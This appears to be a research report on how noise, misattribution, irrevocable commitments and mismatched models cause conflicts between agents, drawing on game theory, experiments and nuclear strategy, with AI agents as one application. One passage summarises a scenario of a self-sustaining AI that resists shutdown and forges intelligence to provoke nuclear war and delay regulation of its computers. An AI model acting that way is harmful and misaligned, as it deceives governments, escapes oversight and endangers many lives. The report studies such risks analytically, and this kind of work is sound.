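An agent can also try to work out whether a defection was an accident. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that learns the rules its opponent seems to follow. If the opponent breaks one of these rules, the program can treat the move as a probable accident, but it revises its model if the new behaviour persists. The program did well in a noisy tournament in 2005. Its method depends on opponents being fairly predictable, as many tournament entries are, so an opponent that deliberately varies its behaviour would be harder to model.

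### How people handle noise

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested what people do when they know that some defections are accidents. In the experiment, 384 people at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a 7/8 chance after each round of continuing with the same partner. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the version. In the main versions, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's, so they couldn't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

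The researchers varied the error rate in the version where cooperating gave the partner 8 points. The table shows how people played in the last four games of each session.

| Error rate | Cooperation overall | Cooperated right after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after starting to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

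People were much slower to punish when accidents were possible. Cooperation did not fall at an error rate of 1/16 but fell substantially at 1/8. Many players said afterwards that they had ignored a first defection because they assumed it was an error. Fudenberg and his co-authors estimated that, with errors at 1/8 and reasonable gains from cooperation, the most common cooperative strategies were to punish only after two or three defections. They found no sign of the Pavlov strategy, even in the version of the game where it was an equilibrium.

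Lenient players could be exploited. Some players reported defecting at the start to take advantage of patient partners, and others cooperated once and then defected, hoping their partner would blame the computer. A player who punishes only after two defections in a row can be exploited by an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that, for this reason, the lenient strategy was not an equilibrium in any version of their game. When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time.

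The experiment seems reliable. An entry in FORRT's replication database, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful. But it would be a mistake to apply the result directly to serious threats. A defection here cost the partner a few points, worth less than 30 cents, so players risked little by waiting for a second or third one before retaliating. An agent that could lose everything in one attack can't safely be as patient.

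### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Forgiving strategies reduce the damage from errors, but if an agent forgives too much, its threat stops working. Green and Porter (1984) showed this for a cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*.

In their model, several firms agree to restrict production and keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean that a firm has secretly produced too much, or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict production again.

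In equilibrium no firm cheats, because the extra profit from cheating is no greater than the expected loss from making a price war more likely. Every firm can work this out, so when the price drops, they all know that weak demand is to blame. They still start a price war, because if they skipped it whenever they were confident that nobody had cheated, they would always skip it, and cheating would then be profitable.

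Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year and is in one a fifth of the time. These numbers are close to estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

Unlike a false alarm, a price war here involves no false belief, but the outcome for an obedient target is much the same. A threatener that can't observe violations directly and has no better evidence may have to punish some innocent behaviour to deter violations. Porter showed in related work that the best cartel agreement gives up some profit in normal times, because firms are then less tempted to cheat, and fewer and shorter price wars are enough to deter them. Similarly, a threatener that demands less can manage with less punishment.

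The cartel has one big advantage over two feuding agents. Every firm sees the same price, so they all know when a price war starts and ends. If each firm relied on its own private signal, one might begin punishing while the others were still cooperating, and they would mistake the punishment for cheating.

### How feuds start and stop

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) offers an explanation of both why spiralling conflict starts and why it stops, while most theories explain only how it starts. In its model, two groups take turns to act, and each generation sees only a signal of what the other group did last. A peaceful act looks aggressive with probability π. A normal group wants to fight if it expects the other group to fight, and otherwise wants peace. Each group also has a small chance of being hostile, in which case it always fights.

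Suppose each group initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is hostile, a peaceful act has a 5% chance (π) of being misread as aggression, and a normal group will risk a peaceful act if it thinks the chance of hostility is below 20%. If the group that acts in period 1 sees aggression, the other side is either hostile (10%) or peaceful and misread (90% × 5% = 4.5%). The chance that it is hostile is 10/14.5, or about 69%, so the group responds aggressively. The next generation on the other side sees real aggression and, without knowing how it started, fights back.

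As time passes, though, aggression says less and less about the other side. A misreading in any earlier period could have started the feud, and the chance that there has been at least one keeps growing. For a group that sees aggression in period t, the probability that the other side is hostile is

μ_t = μ_0 / (μ_0 + (1 − μ_0)(1 − (1 − π)^t)),

where μ_0 is the initial 10%. This falls to about 22% by period 10 and 19% by period 12. At that point the group tries a peaceful act. If the other side is normal and reads the act correctly, peace returns until the next misreading.

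Better perception helps surprisingly little. If π is 0.1% instead of 5%, misreadings are 50 times rarer, but an apparent attack is much stronger evidence of hostility, so a group waits until period 588 before it tries peace. Two normal groups see aggression about 27% of the time when π is 5% and about 24% of the time when it is 0.1%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the loss does not disappear as π approaches zero. It does disappear if the initial suspicion also approaches zero. In this model, accurate sensors are not enough if the agents distrust each other to begin with.

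The result depends on short memories. If a group learned that the other side had misread its peaceful act, it would know that the aggression it faced was not a sign of hostility and would make peace at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that peace still recurs, though at irregular intervals, if groups remember any fixed number of past signals. An AI agent might keep a complete log of its own actions, which would help, but the log wouldn't record how the other side had interpreted them.

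### Blaming the wrong agent

With more than two agents, a threatener can also detect a real attack but punish the wrong agent. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered intrusions into military networks while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

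*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to analyse cyberattacks. In its model, one defender (the threatener, in this report's terms) faces several possible attackers (the targets). After each period, the defender gets a signal that may indicate an attack and point towards a culprit. The defender gains by retaliating against the culprit and loses by retaliating against an innocent party, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough who attacked.

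When a defender can't be sure who attacked it, unrelated attackers affect each other's behavior. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others can then attack more safely, so they attack more. American authorities say that Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect after earlier attacks.

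Better information does not always strengthen deterrence in this model. Reducing false alarms always helps. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can correctly identify who launched the newly detected ones, or if detection has no bearing on identification. But missing an attack completely is better for deterrence than detecting it without being able to attribute it confidently enough to retaliate, because the ambiguous detection makes the defender less sure who launched other attacks that produce the same signal.

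Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can also backfire. In an example with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers, Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but one of its signals can come only from a Saudi attack. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones produce the same signal as Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be sure who is behind that signal, so it stops retaliating to it, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. This in turn makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates and both countries attack whenever they can.

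A defender may also look for more certainty when the evidence is already good enough to act on. Suppose there is one attacker, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure it was attacked. Its sensor detects 75% of attacks and gives a false alarm 25% of the time when there is no attack. The attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. In equilibrium, it attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

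The defender then discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses and that appears in a quarter of all attacks. Finding the snippet makes the defender certain that this attacker is responsible. But an alarm without the snippet is now weaker evidence than before, because a real attack might have contained it. The defender retaliates after only a third of the alarms without the snippet, and the better sensor has led the attacker to attack more often, now a third of the time.

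Baliga and colleagues assume here that attackers know how good the defender's information is. A defender that could keep an improvement secret could only gain from it. The effect also depends on the defender choosing its response after seeing the evidence. A defender that could commit to a response in advance would deter every attacker at least as well, though it should not just promise to retaliate more after every signal. When attacks become rarer, a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms, as in the base-rate example, so the defender may do better to retaliate less after ambiguous signals.

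The model also implies that adding a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use the milder one. But the model includes harm to innocent parties only to the extent that the defender cares about it. If the defender cares little, an option that improves deterrence could make things much worse for everyone else.

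### Provocation by a third party

A third party can also cause errors on purpose, without any noise. When Baliga and colleagues allow one attacker to imitate others, it prefers to imitate those that are already aggressive and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A distinctive style can therefore expose an agent to false accusations, because a clue is more useful to a forger the more reliably it has pointed to one culprit.

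The imitator in that model only wants to avoid blame, but nuclear strategists have long worried about a third party that wants the other two to fight. They call a war provoked this way catalytic, and have usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally that wants its protector to step in, or a terrorist group. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that it could also be an AI system that earns money, pays for its own computing and keeps running without human help, which would make it hard to shut down.

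Such a system would not need access to nuclear weapons. In one of Panda's scenarios, it poses online as an independent analyst of one country's missiles and builds an excellent record. During a crisis it publishes fabricated evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the rival's intelligence service believes it because the source has never been wrong. In another, it breaks into a poorly protected network and sends one government false messages that appear to come from the other. A system might have a motive for this if both governments were about to regulate the computers it ran on, since a crisis between them could delay the rules.

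Panda offers these scenarios as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. They depend on AI systems that can support themselves, which Panda thinks are getting closer but does not claim already exist. The fake analyst would also have to fool intelligence services that may have equally capable AI tools. Even without AI, though, if a threatener reliably retaliates after a certain signal, anyone who can forge that signal can direct the retaliation.

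Forgery also undermines the usual protections against error. In the earlier example, two independent sensors made an alarm 99% reliable. If a forger can fool both, and does so as often as real attacks occur, only about half of double alarms are real. A threatener also gains less by waiting for a second signal, because the forger can fake that one too. Even exposing the forger may not end the crisis. Panda points out that a frightened government might discover that an AI system was behind an attack and still conclude that its rival controlled the system.

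## Commitments that cannot be withdrawn

A threatener that can call off a punishment can correct its mistakes, but a target that knows this may refuse the demand and wait for the threatener to back down. Threateners therefore have a reason to give up the ability to call off a punishment.

### Why agents bind themselves

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) uses a house sale to illustrate the advantage of binding oneself. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Calling $16,000 a final offer won't convince a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Any higher price plus the forfeit would now exceed what the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

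This works only if the buyer is right about the seller's minimum price. If the minimum is really $17,000, a sale would create $3,000 of value for them to share, but the bet prevents it. A smaller forfeit would make a mistaken commitment less costly to abandon, but it would also make the commitment less useful in bargaining. With $2,000 at stake, the buyer could pay $17,000, lose the bet and still come out $1,000 ahead. But a seller who would have accepted $16,000 could then hold out for almost $18,000.

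Even the $5,000 bet has a weakness, because the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer. A buyer who wants to be firmly bound should bet with somebody the seller can't reach, but that person will also be hard to reach if the bet turns out to be a mistake. Schelling also describes a Yale rule that denied instructors the power to change a recorded grade. The rule made it pointless for a student to threaten or plead, but taken literally, it would also have stopped an instructor from correcting an addition mistake.

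Schelling advised threateners to leave themselves as little discretion as possible, because a target that sees a loophole will expect the threatener to use it. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment behind it. Schelling warned that they might fail to, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes, and each side prefers a different one.

### When both sides commit

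Schelling also imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. If two people bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. But if they bargain by letter, and the words bind the writer on signing, their letters can cross in the post and leave both committed to incompatible demands.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 units to divide. Each can try to commit to demanding x units, where x is more than 50, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the other. If neither succeeds, they split the units evenly. If one succeeds, that agent gets x and the other gets the rest. If both succeed, they get nothing. When both try to commit to 90 and each has an even chance of success, they get nothing a quarter of the time, and each averages 37.5 units, less than the 50 from an even split.

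| Whose commitment sticks | Chance | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| Only A's | 25% | 90 | 10 |
| Only B's | 25% | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Each agent expects 37.5 when both try to commit, and would get 50 if neither did. But neither can do better by holding back alone. If B tries to commit, A expects 37.5 from trying and 30 from holding back. If B doesn't try, A expects 70 from trying and 50 from holding back.

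The general condition is simple. Suppose A expects B to try. A's own attempt makes a difference only if it sticks. If B's attempt has failed, A then gains x − 50. If B's has stuck too, A loses the 100 − x that it could have had by giving way. Trying therefore pays when (1 − s)(x − 50) is greater than s(100 − x), which simplifies to

x > 50 + 50s.

When s is 0.5, this applies to any demand above 75. A smaller demand gives the other agent a reason to yield. If both agents are considering a demand of 60, and A expects B to try for it, A gets 45 on average by holding back and 37.5 by trying as well. Conflict is therefore more likely when demands are large, because an agent facing a large demand has little to lose by making its own.

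### What the bargaining models predict

Crawford (1982) first formalized Schelling's idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two agents announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each agent privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. With probability s, the loss is greater than everything at stake, so the agent has to stand firm. Otherwise, it loses nothing by backing down. Crawford showed that if s is low enough, every equilibrium includes some chance of an impasse.

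*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives sharper results for a slightly simplified version of the model. For any s between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the agents reach an impasse with probability s². If s is below one half, an impasse is possible in every equilibrium.

Weak commitments make conflict unavoidable when strong ones don't, because an agent risks little by overreaching when its opponent will probably be able to back down. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of being stuck with its demand (s = 0.2), B asks for 50, and A asks for 60. Both are stuck 4% of the time, and A gets nothing. A alone is stuck 16% of the time and gets 60. B alone is stuck another 16% of the time, and A accepts 50. In the remaining 64% of cases, both back down and split the disputed 10 units, so A gets 55. A's average is 52.8, which is better than the 50 it would have had from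 an even split. If s were 0.8, both would be stuck 64% of the time, and asking for more than 50 would not be worth the risk.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, obtained a stronger result. In their model, trying to commit slightly reduces an agent's payoff. They repeatedly eliminate any strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them one agent gets everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts succeed with a probability s below 1, the only remaining outcome is that both agents try to commit to taking everything, and conflict occurs with probability s².

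In the worked example, when x is 100, the condition for trying holds for every s below 1. If B's bid for everything sticks, A gets nothing whatever it does, so A may as well bid for everything too in case B's attempt fails. Highly reliable commitments then leave both agents badly off. With s at 0.9, they reach an impasse 81% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 9.5.

Dutta objects that in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, an agent whose attempt to commit fails must back down even if the other agent is also backing down, and that the chance of success does not depend on how much the agent demands. In Dutta's main model, the cost of backing down can take any value within a range, and both agents learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. An agent that demands more makes conceding less attractive to its opponent, so the opponent is more likely to stand firm. This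 keeps either agent from demanding everything in equilibrium. If both face the same cost of backing down, they never reach an impasse.

The better model for AI agents probably depends on how they commit. If an agent rewrites its own code, or hands the dispute to a program it cannot recall, its attempt to commit will succeed or fail for technical reasons that have little to do with the size of the demand, which is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption. An agent that stakes its reputation, as a politician does, is closer to Dutta's model.

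Having more parties makes inefficient outcomes harder to avoid if all of them have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* shows that a unanimity rule always allows an inefficient equilibrium, and that efficient ones exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and there are few enough parties. Under majority rules every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can make a deal without a member who holds out.

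People do much better than these models predict, at least in the laboratory. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided 12 euros. A proposer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a responder. If there was no deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have committed to 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2, but most asked for about half or a little more. When both players could commit at the same time, they kept even closer to an equal split, and in late rounds almost no money was wasted. Without commitments, responders often rejected low offers.

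This is encouraging, but commitments always held in the experiment, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which Ellingsen and Miettinen predict conflict most firmly. The players also had an obvious fair split to aim for. Agents with different ideas of fairness might each commit to a demand they consider moderate and still clash.

### What a right to withdraw would change

If the two agents in the worked example could withdraw their commitments after discovering a clash, and then split the 100 evenly, the last row of the table would become 50 each. Each agent would again expect 50, which would eliminate the whole loss.

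The right to withdraw also makes trying to commit more attractive, because agents can back out of a clash without loss. Any demand above 50 is now worth trying. This does no harm if withdrawal always works, but suppose it fails one time in ten. If the agents demand 90, the chance of an impasse still falls from 25% to 2.5%. If they demand 60, the effect depends on how they behaved before. They may have had a convention about who gives way, in which case the chance rises from zero to 2.5%. Without a convention, they might each have tried to commit 40% of the time, which is the symmetric equilibrium. In that case the chance falls from 4% to 2.5%, so even an unreliable right to withdraw is an improvement.

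The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a similar worry about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Agents may demand more from the start if they expect a clash to do them little harm.

The example also assumes that the agents know what will happen after they withdraw. If withdrawing means accepting the other side's terms, each will wait for the other to do it. Suppose only A can withdraw, and B knows it. Whenever both commitments stick, A withdraws and takes 10. A now expects 40 and B expects 60, compared with the 37.5 each would get if neither could withdraw. B gets most of the benefit, so each agent would much prefer the other to be the one that can withdraw.

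One compromise is to let commitments expire. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that lapse at random times. The agents start with incompatible demands and agree once one of the commitments has lapsed, so they lose time rather than everything. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. Expiring commitments would suit a dispute over resources that keep their value, but would be much less useful if the agents had committed to start doing damage as soon as they disagreed.

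Withdrawal is also a bigger problem for threats than for demands. A threatener that is free to drop its threat after a refusal will do so, as in the earlier example of a demand for 30 units. Its right to withdraw must therefore be limited to cases of error.

### Commitment races

If the first agent to commit wins, agents have a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before they have thought it through. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this haste could lead advanced AI systems into disaster. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so ignore matters such as whether someone has bullied them into their present position. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already committed, unless they have a reputation to protect.

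Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments by the time it makes its own, not necessarily on which acts earlier. An agent that can predict its opponent in detail may be influenced by a commitment the opponent hasn't made yet.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

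Suppose the agents are dividing 100 units, and agent B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because the most A could gain is 100 and the most B could gain is 50. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands about 67 and B demands 50, which is about 17 more than there is to divide. Each thinks the other is using threats to take more than its fair share, and each has committed to fight in that case.

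Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to foresee this problem may commit before they are as wise as they will later become. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each benefits individually from committing sooner. Kokotajlo also argues that brutal threats are rare in human society because people can't easily bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to make the threat credible. An AI system might only need to alter its code to bind itself to a threat.

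Kokotajlo was not certain this was a big problem, but in a note added in 2020 he called it one of the most important things to think about. The argument's weak point is its assumption that an agent gains by committing before it understands its opponent. An opponent that hasn't noticed the commitment, or has already made one of its own, will not give way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a simpler case that doesn't depend on a disagreement about fairness. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so they may clash by both locking in the demand before either learns of the other's. Suppose each picks a random moment within ten days to lock in, and would settle for 40% if it learned in time that the other had already done so. They clash 19% of the time if verification takes a day, and less than 1% of the time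 if it takes an hour. If both hurry and pick a moment within the first day instead, the chance of a clash rises to about 8% with one-hour verification, and a clash is certain with one-day verification.

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far more capable than any human) would be under no such time pressure. In its scenario, agents learn about each other's commitments by simulating each other, so an agent can put off the simulation until it has thought for as long as it likes and settled on a moderate commitment. Each agent knows that the other may also be putting off its simulation, so neither gains by making an irrevocable commitment early.

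The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if the agents misjudge each other slightly. Each commits to demanding a share of a pie and to a graded punishment. Suppose both ask for 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Because of this extra punishment, each agent also punishes the other for punishing it, and the losses build up until each has 47%. Together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The extra punishment discourages an agent from asking for 70% in case its opponent asks for only 30%.

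The rule works much worse for larger misjudgments. If both sides ask for (50 + k)%, each ends up with (50 − 3k)%. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, where both ask for 60%, each would get 20%. If both asked for about 67%, each would get nothing.

The post's author began to doubt the argument within days. The first worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced before committing, though the author still put the chance that the solution works at 75%. Three days later, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could decide to give way to any opponent that became immovable without knowing about this decision. This would get the agent a better result against such opponents without encouraging more of them, since they didn't know. But if enough agents reason like this, becoming immovable is an advantage after all, and agents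 will again race to do it. The author continued to think that graded punishment could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. That part of the proposal seems more useful, because it doesn't require the agents to predict each other perfectly.

### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a nearly irrevocable threat, known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, this secret system could launch thousands of nuclear warheads automatically if an attack killed or cut off the country's top commanders. In November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair writes that the Soviets were exercising the system.

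Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe Perimeter as only semi-automatic. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch. On this account, several things had to go wrong for a mistaken launch to happen, and a person could still stop it. But the conditions were not independent, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or a terrorist, could have set off the sensors and cut the link.

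Keeping Perimeter secret made little sense if its purpose was to make a threat credible. As Schelling noted of the house buyer, binding oneself needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side knows about it. But Perimeter also served to ensure retaliation after a surprise attack. In principle, this could have made a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who trusted the system had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. However, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, could itself falsely detect an attack and start a war. RAND, an American research organisation, treats this as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear conflict.

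Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British citizens to test whether automation makes an openly announced nuclear threat more effective. In the survey's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if the alliance attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some respondents read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and the rest that a computer would launch automatically. The second group put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 10.9% of the first group.

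In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) repeated the survey with about 1,060 people, leaving out the statement that a computer would have the final say. They also put both versions of the threat to 117 members of the British Parliament. Automation raised the public's belief in the threat by just over 13 points. The members of Parliament did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, but they were nine points more willing to back down from it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain about their estimates, or worried that nobody can bargain with a computer.

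These effects are modest, and a real threatener might not achieve them, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would be reluctant to show anyone the source code, in case an enemy found a weakness in it, and it could gain by falsely claiming to have such a system. It is also hard to infer much about deterrence from the results without knowing how people judged the risk of an accident. Compliance depends on the gap between the chance of harm after refusing and after complying, so if automation raised both by 12 points, the target would have no more reason to comply than before.

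### The price of a second check

A threatener can bind itself to punish refusals but let a second check cancel the punishment if no refusal occurred. This is a middle option between a threat that nobody can stop and one that the threatener can drop at will. Whoever runs the check must consider only whether the refusal happened. If they also consider whether the punishment is still worth carrying out, they will nearly always cancel it.

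Any check will make some mistakes. Suppose that without one, a refusal always leads to punishment, and a target that complies has a 2% chance of being punished by mistake. Suppose also that the check blocks 90% of these mistaken punishments and 20% of the punishments for actual refusals.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after a refusal, q | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of harm after payment, e | 2% | 0.2% |
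| Deterrent force, q − e | 0.98 | 0.798 |
| Smallest harm that secures a payment of 30 | 30.6 | 37.6 |
| Paying target's expected loss from accidents, if H is 100 | 2 | 0.2 |

With the check, the threat keeps about 80% of its force and accidents become ten times rarer. If the threatened harm, H, is 100, that is easily enough to make the target pay 30, which only requires q − e to be above 0.3. The check makes the target stop paying only if H is between about 31 and 38. A threatener could restore its full deterrent by raising H from 100 to 123, and a paying target's expected loss from accidents would still be only about 0.25.

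A threatener that is sure of these numbers should want the check, because the target still complies and the threatener carries out fewer mistaken punishments, which are bad for the threatener too. If it is unsure how much the target fears the harm, it may see losing a fifth of its deterrent as a risk, and most of the check's benefit goes to the target.

The check is more likely to make the threat fail if the target already doubts the threat. If q starts at 35%, the check lowers it to 28%, and a threat of 100 no longer secures 30. Targets may also learn to deceive the checker. If three in four targets that refuse can persuade the checker that they paid, q falls to 25% and the threat fails for the same reason. Proof of payment that is hard to forge would help, but a target accused of an attack may be unable to prove that it did nothing.

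In other cases there isn't time for a check. The National Security Archive (2019) published a 1979 memorandum in which Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, of the White House national security staff, criticised a plan that allowed the United States to launch its missiles while under attack. Odom thought electronic warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify such a rapid launch, and pointed out that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. But if a country believes it will lose its missiles by waiting, a slow check may block far more than 20% of real triggers. The country can take time to check if it has weapons that would survive the attack.

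Making accidents ten times rarer may not be enough if the harm is catastrophic. If the false-trigger rates in the table apply to each year of a standing threat, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years falls from about 64% to about 10%. A 10% risk might be tolerable for a threat to delete a backed-up database, but not for a threat to destroy a city.

Finally, the check can catch only false triggers. If a target really has refused, the check will let the punishment go ahead, even if the threatener caused the refusal by misjudging what the target wanted or could afford to pay.

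## Wrong models of the other agent

A modelling error is an agent's wrong belief about another agent. It can lead to a conflict that both wanted to avoid, even if they observe each other accurately and act exactly as they intend. For example, a committed threatener might demand 30 because it thinks the target takes the threat seriously. If the target thinks the threat is a bluff, it refuses, and the threatener's program carries out the threat.

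### Two estimates of the same game

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) gives a small example, noisy Chicken, in which neither agent acts foolishly. As in ordinary Chicken, there are two equilibria, each with one agent going straight and the other swerving. But neither agent sees the true payoffs. Each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of them, perhaps because the two agents used different methods on the same data.

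Each agent works out which equilibrium has the higher total payoff in the game it sees, and plays its own part in that equilibrium. In the true game the two are equally good, so a tiny error determines which one an agent chooses. Agent A goes straight if it overestimates its own gain from going straight, and agent B goes straight if it underestimates A's gain. The errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, so the agents crash a quarter of the time, both swerve a quarter of the time, and coordinate half the time.

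For example, suppose an agent gets 3 for going straight alone, 1 for swerving alone, 2 if both swerve and −10 in a crash. If these outcomes are equally likely, each agent averages (3 + 1 + 2 − 10)/4 = −1, compared with 2 if they always chose the same equilibrium. More accurate estimates don't help, since only the direction of the error matters. They would help if one equilibrium were clearly better, because small errors would then rarely change an agent's choice.

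A game may have several equilibria, and an agent that plays its part in one can do very badly against an agent that plays its part in another. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection. Agents that learn by trial and error have it too. The Center on Long-Term Risk looked at LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how an agent's moves will change what its opponent learns. Agents from separate training runs cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they often failed to coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If each run is equally likely to settle on either composer, agents from different runs will mismatch half of the time, although each run looks successful on its own.

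*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) argues that research on learning agents has mostly used games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. Many real disputes are closer to Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

*Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why an agent might choose not to find out the other's plan before fixing its own, even though doing so could avoid a clash. Suppose B can look at A's bargaining program on a trusted server before choosing its own. A knows that an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt, so A has a reason to make its program demand more whenever B has looked. B can then either look and get a worse deal, or commit without looking and risk a conflict. A program that automatically lowers its demands after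 detecting a clash has the same weakness. DiGiovanni claims only that these methods aren't guaranteed to prevent clashes, not that clashes are inevitable. The argument requires that A can tell whether B has looked.

### Agreeing on a model first

Clifton's proposed remedy is collaborative game specification, a family of methods in which agents agree on one model of their situation before they bargain. In noisy Chicken, each agent reports the payoffs it sees. They average the two reports and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. Because both use the same game, they can't crash.

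A would like to exaggerate what A gains by going straight, and B would like to understate it. Clifton's agents therefore refuse to combine reports that differ by more than 8σ, where σ is the scale of the noise, and go back to acting on their own estimates. Clifton found this cut-off by trial and error, and says that a real training process would search for the best one.

Clifton simulated the game 1,000 times with σ at 0.5. Each agent could distort its report by 0, σ/3, 2σ/3 or σ. Clifton treated the choice of distortion as a game between the agents' developers and found a single equilibrium. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, though, a cut-off of 8σ is very loose. Even when both agents distort by the full σ, their reports differ by more than 8σ only about once in 90,000 games. Neither agent risks much by exaggerating, so only the limit on how far they can lie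 protects the talks.

A cut-off of 2σ shows the trade-off better. The table uses the same bell curve and the payoffs from the earlier example.

| Reports | Talks fail | Agents crash | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | – | 25% | −1.0 |
| Both honest | 16% | 7% | 1.1 |
| A exaggerates by σ, B is honest | 26% | 18% | 0.2 |
| Both exaggerate by σ | 50% | 25% | −1.0 |

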